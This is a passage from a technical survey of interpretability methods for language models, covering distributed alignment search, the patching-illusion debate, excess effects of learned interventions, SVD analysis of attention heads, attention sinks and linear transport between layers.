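2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the causal model on the base, but give the variable its value from the source. The output is the target for that pair.
3. Start from a random orthogonal matrix R. Rotate both activations with R, copy the first k coordinates from source to base, and rotate back. The first k rows of R are the columns of U.
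4. Let the network finish its run and compute the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the target. Adjust R by gradient descent to lower this loss, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
5. On new pairs, measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, that is, whether (w = x) = (y = z). DAS found subspaces for the two inner equalities with an IIA of 100%, although they measured this on the training pairs. Assigning the two equalities to individual neurons gave an IIA of at most 73%.

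They then ran a second search inside the subspace for w = x, to check whether it stored only the identities of the objects. The search for the identity of w reached only 51%, about chance. The same test gave a different result on BERT, which they had fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence implies another. One subspace seemed to encode whether a word such as "dog" implies a word such as "mammal", with an IIA of 100%. But the second search split it into parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. A subspace can therefore pass the test for a relation even if it stores only the identities of the related items.

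DAS can also raise the IIA in an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues tested this on networks with a 16-dimensional input. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. DAS therefore needs an untrained network as a control when the activation space is large.

### Learning the dimension

The number of dimensions k is fixed during training, so a thorough search of a 1,024-dimensional activation would need 1,024 runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with Boundless DAS, which learns where the subspace begins and ends among the rotated coordinates. Each coordinate i of the new activation is a mixture,

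(1 − m_i) × base value + m_i × source value,

with the weight

m_i = σ((i − a)/β) · σ((b − i)/β).

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), a and b are trainable boundaries, and β controls how sharp they are. With a = 0, b = 10 and β = 1, coordinate 8 has a weight of 0.88 and coordinate 12 a weight of 0.12. Because the weights change smoothly, gradient descent can move the boundaries. β shrinks during training until nearly every weight is 0 or 1. The subspace's dimension is then the number of coordinates between the boundaries.

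Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with prompts that asked it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four causal models that all solve the task perfectly. Two compare the amount with one or both prices, and their IIA reached or exceeded 85%, against about 50% for a random rotation. The other two, which compute the midpoint of the price range or treat the range as a single variable, peaked at about 72%, against about 60% for a random rotation. Interventions can therefore distinguish between algorithms that give identical answers. However, an IIA above the model's own accuracy is odd, because it means that some swaps correct the model's mistakes.

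An intermediate IIA can have a simple explanation. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 small learned to compute "(A and B) or C", where each condition is true half the time. At one place before the final position, DAS found a subspace for the answer with an IIA of about 78%. Li and colleagues then divided the inputs into two groups so that swaps within each group nearly always worked. "A and B" was always false in one group, so the answer equaled C, and always true in the other.

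The subspace evidently carried C and not the answer. A subspace containing only C should score 81%. The swap gives the right result whenever the source's C is true, which is half the time. When the source's C is false, the swap is right only if base and source agree on "A and B", which happens with probability 10/16.

### Benchmarks, and maps that are too flexible

*RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. If a swap makes the model place Rome in Asia, the model should still say that people there speak Italian. The benchmark compares five families of methods on Llama-2-7B, and a version of DAS trained on both requirements did best. Whole-state patching cannot pass this test because it copies the entire activation, which transfers every attribute together.

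*MIB* (2025) compares DAS with principal components, SAE features and the ordinary coordinates of the activation. For the last three, a learned mask selects which components to swap. DAS performed best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary coordinates. In the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition that extends *MIB*, DAS's scores, averaged over layers, ranged from 31 to 95 out of 100 depending on the task, model and variable. Both submitted methods built on DAS, and one added a non-linear network to the rotation. The organisers cautioned that such non-linear maps are highly expressive.

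Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that if the map from activations to variables can be any function, finding a match between a network and a causal model means nothing. The concern in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) follows from this result.

Suppose every input gives a different activation. An invertible map can then send each activation to a pair (v, r), where v is the value of any variable we choose and r identifies the rest of the input. Swapping v often creates a pair that no input has produced. No input fixes where the inverse map sends this pair, so we can choose a map that sends it to an activation that gives the output the causal model predicts. Every swap then succeeds because the map does the causal model's computation.

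A rotation has much less freedom, but Sutter and colleagues observed that linear maps sometimes reach an IIA above the network's accuracy and suggested that these maps may partly learn the task themselves.

Grant and colleagues describe a form of DAS that allows any invertible map. The map splits an activation into one part for each variable and an extra part, the behavioural null-space, that doesn't affect behaviour. Departures from normal activations are harmless if they stay inside the null-space. Grant and colleagues call the misleading departures, which activate a hidden pathway, "pernicious".

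### The patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap along a single direction can activate such a pathway. Their example is a network that copies its input x, with hidden activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. They call h₁ "disconnected" because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. They call h₂ "dormant" because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output. The input reaches the output only through h₃.

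With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the two activations differ by (4, 0, 4). The projection of this difference onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 is (2, 2, 0), so swapping along that direction changes the base activation to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output that replacing the input would give, yet the third coordinate is unchanged. The swap works because the direction combines the first coordinate, which varies with the input, with the second, which affects the output.

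Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct answer is the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name comes first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to look for a direction that encodes name order in the activations of this MLP's 3,072 neurons. The MLP's output matrix maps these activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on later layers.

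The table shows how much each swap reduces the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it favours the wrong name.

| Part copied from the source | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Component that later parts read | 14% | 128% |
| Component that they do not read | 0% | 14% |

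In the MLP, removing the unread component eliminates most of the effect, although that component can't influence the output by itself. In the residual stream it makes little difference. (For the residual stream, "read" refers to the three attention heads that copy the right name, because the later layers together read every direction.)

When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's learned weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the learned weights were not necessary. They expect similar directions in any MLP between two components that pass information through the residual stream. Such directions would also explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream and supporting its results with other kinds of evidence.

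One could also describe the copying network as containing two extra signals that always cancel. Swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes the output by −4, which cancels the +4 from the illusory direction. Swapping the third coordinate adds another +4, the same change as replacing the input. Makelov and colleagues concede that this description is consistent with their results, but they consider it unlikely for real models, because every MLP between the two communicating components would have to contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

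### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer does not read, so even a faithful direction may have an unread component. In the copying network, they apply the test to the third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. A swap along its read component, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so this direction fails the test.

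This counterexample depends on the length of the vector. The read component has a length of 0.45, and the swap formula contains the vector twice, so the effect is multiplied by 0.45², or about 0.2. Rescaling the vector to length one gives an output of exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the direction look even worse. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with one output reads only one direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which leaves the GPT-2 results as the real evidence.

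Wu and colleagues also dispute those results. They regard the MLP direction as a failure to find anything because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that accounts for nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

The criticism of a second experiment is harder to answer. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The corresponding causal model returns the source's answer, and a direction trained on one pair may not work for others.

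The two groups agree on the algebra but disagree on whether an effect that the model does not normally produce can help explain the model. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported example of such an effect as evidence of "latent causal structure".

### How a part can exceed the whole

In the table above, the learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect (141%) than the entire residual stream (124%). Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen.

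Let z be the model's score for the source's answer minus its score for the base's answer, and let Δ = h_s − h_b. The gradient w describes how z depends on the activation, so a small change v in the activation changes z by about wᵀv. "To first order" means that we use only this linear approximation. Copying the whole state adds Δ, with an effect of wᵀΔ. Swapping along a direction d of length one adds ddᵀΔ, with an effect of

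e(d) = (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ).

The first factor measures how strongly the output depends on d, and the second how much the two inputs differ along d. The product equals dᵀ(wΔᵀ)d. Since dᵀAd = dᵀAᵀd for any matrix A, only the symmetric part of wΔᵀ matters. Averaging over the input pairs gives

e(d) = dᵀMd, with M = average of (wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)/2.

The average effect of the whole state is the average of wᵀΔ, which is the trace of M (tr M). For any complete set of orthogonal directions d₁, d₂, …, the terms d_iᵀMd_i sum to this trace, so the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part's effect can exceed the whole effect only if the other parts' effects sum to a negative number. As in PCA, the direction that maximizes dᵀMd is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

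In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, the change in the activation is Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. The matrix M, with rows (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), has eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207. The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w, at (0.92, 0.38). Swapping along it adds (0.85, 0.35), which has an effect of about 1.207, the larger eigenvalue. The rest of Δ, (0.15, −0.35), has an effect of −0.207, the smaller eigenvalue.

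The two inputs have the same second coordinate. The learned part moves that coordinate up by 0.35, and the other part would move it back down. Leaving out the other part therefore increases the effect, but it does not isolate the variable better, because the variable's own direction is (1, 0) and has an effect of exactly 1.

If the gradient is w = (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, because the output does not depend on the coordinate that changed. But a swap along (1, 1)/√2 adds (0.5, 0.5) to the state and has an effect of 0.5. This is the patching illusion. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

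For a single pair, the size of the possible excess depends only on the angle θ between Δ and w. If d lies between them, at an angle φ from Δ, then

e(d) = ‖w‖‖Δ‖ cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½‖w‖‖Δ‖ [cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)],

which is largest at φ = θ/2. The effect of the whole state is ‖w‖‖Δ‖ cos θ, so for angles below 90 degrees

largest effect / whole effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ).

The ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees.

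Whether training finds a direction with a larger effect than copying the whole state depends on the loss. Cross-entropy reaches zero only if the model assigns the target a probability of 1. Copying the whole state usually leaves that probability below 1, so a direction with a larger effect can lower the loss further. A squared error between the effect and a chosen value is lowest when the effect equals that value.

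### Measuring the excess

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks from six published sources, including grammar, sentiment, facts about entities and the name task. They used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They measure effects in units of the total effect T, which is the change in z when the whole input is replaced.

The study began at the readout, the last layer's output at the last token. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow, so copying the whole state there has an effect of exactly T. The study kept 1,168 combinations of task and model in which T was clearly positive. The effect of one-dimensional DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of them, and the median effect ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T across models.

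They then changed only the loss, keeping the same initial directions. With a squared error aimed at T, the median distance from T was 3.0%. In tasks with two possible answers, the angle formula predicted the largest achievable effect before any training, with a median error of 2% to 6% depending on the model, excluding Gemma-2, which limits its output scores. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, so most of the change in the activation lay in directions that barely affect the answer.

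In some grammar tasks, the source and base differ in both the noun and its number, as with "senators" and "minister". The change of noun could work against the change of number and so lower the score of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by rebuilding the pairs so that only the number differed. The excess was as large as before, with medians of 1.20T to 2.14T, compared with 1.17T to 2.09T on the original pairs.

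Inside the network, patching the whole state at a single site usually produces only part of T, so the effect has to be measured at each site. In the six smallest models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The median excess at those sites was 0.14T.

At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of the DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04T, but a map of DAS scores would still suggest that the model uses all of these sites.

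Much of the excess inside the network involves attention. The last token's attention weight on an earlier position depends on the activation there, and patching along a learned direction can increase that weight where patching in the source's full activation does not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

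The result also depends on the target of the squared error. Training toward T still produced a larger effect than whole-state patching, by a median of 0.09T. Training toward the effect of whole-state patching at the same site produced an effect close to that target. An excess can also occur without training. Excluding the name task, the difference of means had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching and the average gradient had 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times.

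### Matching the source's predictions

Bao and colleagues (2026) had already argued that training a subspace to maximise a target's probability encourages overfitting. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, their method, CDAS, keeps the swap from DAS but compares the model's full next-token probabilities after the swap, p, with those from the source run, q. It minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2,

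where KL(p ‖ m) is the average of log(p/m) under the probabilities p. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal, so there is no reward for becoming more certain than the source run.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests at the readout, CDAS had a median effect of 0.91T to 1.06T, depending on the model. Individual results ranged from −0.15T to 1.95T, because the divergence depends on the probability of every token, not just those of the two answers.

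Inside the network, CDAS has the same problem as a squared error aimed at T, because it fits the output of the whole source run at a site that may contribute little to that output. Of the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, CDAS changed the output at 3,720 and cross-entropy at 4,300.

### Published scores

CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, ranks methods by the size of their effects. Its published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code had swapped the base and source token positions, an error that affects 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS had larger effects than whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. DAS still led on the 19 affected tasks after they corrected the code. Its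 lead comes from effects larger than those of whole-state patching, so it is not evidence that DAS locates variables better.

Benchmarks such as *RAVEL* and *MIB* reveal less of this because they mostly count correct outputs. At the readout, DAS had a median accuracy of 96% to 100%, depending on the model, and whole-state patching had 93% to 97%. When both methods are correct on every pair, accuracy cannot show that one has three times the effect of the other. A method that beats DAS on these benchmarks may find the variable more precisely or may only have a larger excess.

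### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect divided by the reference. Attribute any excess to the direction that the training objective selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
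3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

In each case, the researcher should also repeat the swap with attention weights held at their base values. The table shows the results of this check on Qwen2.5-0.5B as it judges a film review that includes the words "sweet" and "cherished". All effects are given as multiples of T.

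| Site | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

In the first column, "sweet" at layer 8 is more important than "cherished" at layer 10, but DAS alone gives the opposite order. Holding attention fixed removes nearly all of the excess at "cherished" but none at the readout, where no attention follows.

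### Limits of the analysis

The formula dᵀMd ignores curvature in the network's response, which can matter for large swaps. It works well at the readout of most models, where tr M was typically within 4% of T. In Gemma-2-9B, which limits its output scores with a non-linear function, the largest measured effect exceeded the prediction in 47 of 71 tasks. Removing the limit eliminated these cases. Inside the network, at least one DAS run exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The prediction is only a rough guide there, but the three-step check can still be used because it compares measured effects.

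The effect of part of an activation also need not exceed the effect of the whole. If different pairs depend on different directions, no single direction works for all of them. In the name task with twenty names, the effect of the best single direction stayed below T in every model, but DAS subspaces with 16 or more dimensions exceeded T in every model. The rule that effects add up applies only to orthogonal parts of an activation, so it does not cover SAE features or non-linear maps. Inside the network, the experiments used only one-dimensional subspaces, and none of the models was instruction-tuned.

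Whole-state patching measures a net effect, so a ratio above 1 does not prove that a direction is wrong. If an activation contains both a signal and a component that opposes it, patching a direction that isolates the signal has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole state, but other tests supported it. It closely matched the direction that the name-copying heads read, with a cosine of 0.78, and the heads in layers 7 and 8 that pass on the order of the names wrote to it. Conversely, the illusory direction in the copying network has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so comparing effect sizes would not detect it.

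## Which subspaces do the model's weights determine?

A subspace learned by intervening depends on the chosen prompts and the training objective. A model's weights are the same for every input, and they restrict each attention head to certain subspaces of the residual stream. Researchers can calculate these subspaces without running the model, but they need activations to find out which directions within them matter.

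### What one head can read and write

An attention head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. In Llama-3-8B each has 4,096 rows and 128 columns. Let h_i be the normalised residual-stream vector at the current position, and h_j the one at the same or an earlier position. The head computes a query W_Qᵀh_i and a key W_Kᵀh_j, and their inner product gives the attention score

h_iᵀ(W_Q W_Kᵀ)h_j / √128.

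The softmax function turns the scores for all positions into attention weights a_ij that add up to 1. The head then adds

Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_Vᵀ)h_j

to the stream at position i. The query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ therefore decides where the head attends, and the value-output product W_O W_Vᵀ decides what it copies from there.

Both products are 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, but their rank is at most 128. Every output of the head lies in the subspace spanned by the columns of W_O, which has about 3% of the stream's dimensions. The head also reads from a limited subspace, so a change to h_j that is orthogonal to every column of W_K and W_V does not affect what the head does at later positions. In Llama-3-8B, groups of four heads share their key and value matrices, so all four copy from the same 128-dimensional subspace. An MLP layer has no comparable limit, because its 14,336 neurons have more than enough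 reading directions to span the whole stream.

Llama models also rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The query-key product becomes W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. As Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Attention*, R acts only after the head has reduced each vector to 128 numbers. R changes how query directions pair with key directions, but it doesn't let the head read any new directions.

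### Paired directions and channels

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the value-output product into terms of rank one:

W_O W_Vᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₁₂₈u₁₂₈v₁₂₈ᵀ.

The reading directions v_k are mutually orthogonal, as are the writing directions u_k. Each term takes the component of the attended activation along v_k, multiplies it by the singular value σ_k, and writes the result along u_k.

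Suppose a head in a four-dimensional stream turns (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) into (0, 0, 2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂). Its value-output product has rank two, so its singular value decomposition has two terms. The first reads along (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and writes along (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 with σ₁ = 3. The second reads along (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and writes along (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 with σ₂ = 1. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the two terms contribute (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5) and (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5), which add up to the head's output, (0, 0, 2, 1).

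If a later head reads along one of these writing directions, the two heads have a channel between them. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for such channels in 2021. With W for the matrix that writes and R for the matrix that reads, it is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. R is the later head's value-output product if the signal affects what that head copies, and its query-key product, transposed for queries, if the signal affects where it attends. Wang (2026) shows in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that

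C² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl,

where q_l is the share of the writer's squared singular values that belongs to its l-th writing direction, p_k is the same share for the reader's k-th reading direction, and θ_kl is the angle between the two. If the orientations are random, C² averages exactly 1/d in a d-dimensional stream.

If the later head in the example reads only the difference between the last two coordinates, along (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2, its reading direction exactly matches the first head's second writing direction. But that direction accounts for only 1/(9 + 1) of the sum of the squared singular values, so C² is 0.1, below the chance level of 0.25. Scoring the second term by itself gives C² = 1, so a low score for the whole head doesn't rule out a perfect match between one of its terms and the later head.

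### Channels in trained models

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) reports this problem in GPT-2 small, on the same name task that Makelov and colleagues studied. "Inhibition" heads reduce the attention that a later "mover" head gives to the repeated name, so the mover head copies the other name. Earlier experiments had established that these heads interact, but their composition scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads. After an SVD, a single term often stood out. In one inhibition head, one term scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's 64 terms.

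Deleting the highest-scoring term from one inhibition head generally lowered the mover head's preference for attending to the correct name by 7% to 14%. Merullo and colleagues also replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of the term's writing direction. Changing the multiple switched the mover head's attention between the first and second name, regardless of which name was correct, so the channel encodes a position in the list rather than a particular name.

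Three such directions together could steer attention among longer lists of objects. When the researchers set the three coordinates to match the correct answer's position, accuracy on three-object lists rose from 64% to 86%. This edit supplies the answer's position, so it shows that later layers can use the signal, but not that the model could have computed it. With nine or ten objects, the coordinate regions for different positions became small and fragmented.

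Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copy it. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant term in the channel that feeds an induction head's keys. Wang found this channel in the same model using the score for whole heads, which ranked the expected earlier head first for all five induction heads. The two results are compatible if the channel uses many directions, which seems likely because it must carry a token's identity.

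Wang scored every possible connection in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above or below chance. In untrained models, only 2% to 3% were that far from chance in either direction. To test whether the scores predict function, Wang used them to divide GPT-2 small's heads into groups. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads. Replacing the outputs of these 30 heads with averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random text, compared with 60.8% for the five induction heads alone and a median of 1.9% for matched random groups.

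A second test is less convincing. Wang pooled the reading and writing directions of all heads, selected two directions related to position, and removed them from the stream at every layer. This eliminated 82% to 96% of the copying ability in six models. But in the three Pythia models, the loss on ordinary text rose by 8.1 to 9.7 nats, and guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. Those models could hardly predict anything, so the result does not show that the two directions are specific to copying. In the GPT-2 models, the loss rose less, by 1.3 to 3.4 nats.

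### Several functions in one component

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used the SVD to look for separate functions within single heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. They decomposed each head's query-key and value-output products and each MLP's input and output matrices, with the bias terms included. They then learned a mask value between 0 and 1 for every singular direction. Training kept the masked model's predictions close to the original model's while pushing as many mask values as possible towards zero.

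The three tasks were the name task, completing a date range with a later year ("from the year 1314 to the year 13"), and choosing a pronoun ("So David is a really great friend, isn't").

| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Same prediction as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| Later year | 95.2% | not reported | not reported | 33% |
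| Pronoun | 96.8% | 75% | 77% | 86% |

A few directions are nearly enough for predicting pronouns. The evidence is weaker for years, because the masked model usually chose a different token, though that token may still be correct since more than one year can be.

Within one name-copying head, different query-key directions responded to different tokens. One had an average value of 3.5 on names and −4.4 on action words such as "went". Another responded most strongly to names, often more at the first mention than at later ones, and a third responded almost only to the first token of the text. Ahmad and colleagues describe when each direction is active, but acknowledge that they have not established what each one contributes to the model's behaviour.

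Ahmad and colleagues did intervene on pronouns. Multiplying a value-output writing direction by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it directly favours, and several directions favoured "he" or "she". They replaced the coordinate along each pronoun direction with its average for the opposite gender, then added the resulting change to the final residual stream. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the directions' strength raised the figures to 100% and 67%, and multiplying it by five brought both to 100%. The amplified interventions show that the directions can control the pronoun, but the unamplified one is a better guide to how much they normally affect it.

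Using singular directions as units also assumes that the model's features line up with them. The SVD returns orthogonal directions whether or not the features are orthogonal. If two singular values are equal, the SVD determines only the plane their directions span, not the axes within it. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives theoretical and experimental support for alignment under some conditions. It also derives a testable sign of alignment, which is that only a few singular directions should account for the attention score when a pair of tokens contains one matching pair of features.

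### Which directions real inputs use

The pronoun direction with the largest singular value, 22.1, favours "her" and "herself", but its mask value was nearly zero. The coordinate along it averaged 0.76 on masculine prompts and 0.77 on feminine ones, so it could not help distinguish them. The direction may still affect the output, because the masking procedure replaces whatever it removes from a value-output matrix with the contribution from a contrasting prompt. This replacement does not change a constant contribution.

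If every token has the same coordinate along a key direction, the corresponding term in the query-key product adds the same amount to all the scores for a given query, which doesn't change the attention weights after softmax. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 12 and 11. With rotary position embeddings, the term instead favors certain distances between tokens, but it still carries no information about the tokens themselves.

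Sanyal and colleagues therefore rank each query-key term by

σ_k √(variance along its query direction × variance along its key direction),

with variances measured across the tokens of sample texts. In Llama-2-7B, removing low-ranked terms in layers 8 to 11, which the method had identified as redundant, raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 5.47 to 5.58. Truncating layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11. The ranking has a blind spot, because it also gives zero to a term whose query coordinate is constant but whose key coordinate varies. Such a term makes every query favour the same keys, which does affect attention.

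On real inputs, a head may also use far fewer dimensions than its weights allow. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) reports that 20 singular values account for 98% of the variance in centred attention scores on texts of 256 tokens. The low measured rank of attention outputs likewise depends on both the weights and the inputs.

### Directions that barely affect the next token

The unembedding matrix W_U also has an SVD, with reading directions v_k and singular values σ_k. Moving the final activation one unit along v_k moves the vector of token scores a distance of σ_k, so directions with small singular values have little direct effect on the prediction. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark" (256 of 5,120 in Llama-2-13B).

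The model does use this subspace. Cancedda removed parts of the spectrum from the output of the MLP in layer 3, and the model's loss stayed high until the filter let the dark directions through. This MLP adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector at the first token of every text. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when it has nothing useful to copy. Many heads then attend to the first token, which serves as an "attention sink". The dark vector makes this possible, and copying from it hardly changes the next-token scores.

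Two further experiments support this explanation. Swapping the dark components between different texts did not cause the same jump in loss. The first token's vector is the same in every text, so the swap left the sink intact. Removing the dark component at the first token alone did cause the jump. When Cancedda kept the dark directions, removing the 25% of directions just above them after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. The experiments cover only Llama 2 models before instruction tuning, and other models may create their sinks differently.

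A dark component can also affect the prediction through the final normalisation, which divides the activation by its length. If the dark component is as long as the rest of the vector, it makes the whole vector √2 times longer and shrinks the other contributions to the token scores by 29%. This makes the prediction less certain, even though the dark component does not favour any token.

### Linear maps between layers

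The spectrum of one matrix leaves open how much of an early activation survives to a later layer. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, estimated this in Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They fitted a matrix T and a constant b that predict a later activation at the same token from an earlier one:

h_later ≈ T h_early + b.

These operators come from recorded activations, so they describe what the network does on typical text. Szablewski and Masiak tested them by using them to predict how strongly SAE features activate. If the prediction succeeds, the feature, or a linear combination that yields it, was already present in the earlier layer. If it fails, the layers in between may have computed the feature non-linearly, or attention may have brought it from another token.

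Replacing the true activations with predicted ones at five of 256 positions raised perplexity only slightly when the gap between layers was small. For gaps of fewer than five layers, the increase was below 1.2% of the increase from setting the activations to zero. For a gap of ten layers, it was 7.1%. This success is partly expected because the residual stream carries earlier activations forward by addition.

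Szablewski and Masiak measured the size of the transported subspace using canonical correlations, ρ_i, which are found by pairing directions in the two layers so that the coordinates along each pair correlate as strongly as possible. Their measure of size, the effective dimension, is the participation ratio of the squared correlations. For activations at layer 10, it was 2,198 for a gap of one layer, 1,453 for seven and 1,291 for ten. The ratio depends on how evenly the squared correlations are spread, not on how strong they are, so it would be 2,304 even if all 2,304 squared correlations were only 0.01. An effective dimension of 1,291 therefore doesn't mean that 1,291 directions pass through ten layers intact.

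A fitted operator is an approximation for many inputs. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) instead finds a linear map that is exact for a single input. The method runs the model once and freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the non-linear factors in the MLPs at their values from that run. The resulting map is linear, with one matrix for each input token, and reproduces the final activation with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

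These matrices have a few dominant directions. Their stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, averaged 1.01 for the first token in Qwen-3-4B and 1.06 in Llama-3.2-3B, over 100 short phrases. But the matrices differ for each input, even though the model's weights are fixed, because the normalisation factor shrinks as the activation's norm grows and the attention weights depend on the text. The same value-output product can therefore dominate the output on one input and contribute almost nothing on another.

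The frozen map also does not predict the effect of a small change to the input. The function x² is x times x, so freezing the first factor at x = 3 gives the linear map 3x, which is correct at 3. At 3.1 it gives 9.3 instead of 9.61. The derivative at 3 is 6, which predicts 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6. Methods that estimate how a change in an activation affects the output therefore use derivatives, sometimes averaged over many texts to get a single map.

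## How can subspaces be found without naming a concept first?

Probes and interchange interventions find only concepts that a researcher has chosen in advance. PCA and the SVD of a weight matrix don't need a chosen concept, but they return orthogonal directions ranked by variance or singular value, and one function may be spread over many of them. Two newer methods start from unlabelled activations. Grouped sparse autoencoders treat each activation as a sum of vectors from a few subspaces, chosen from thousands. Neighbour distance minimisation divides the whole space into a dozen or so orthogonal subspaces. With both methods, a researcher still has to work out what each subspace represents.

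### Why single directions split a feature

An SAE turns an activation h into a long list of non-negative numbers a₁, …, a_m, called latents, and reconstructs the activation as

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m,

where each d_j is a learned direction of length one. In the standard form, training minimises the average of

½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_m).

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the ℓ₁ penalty, pushes most latents to zero. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

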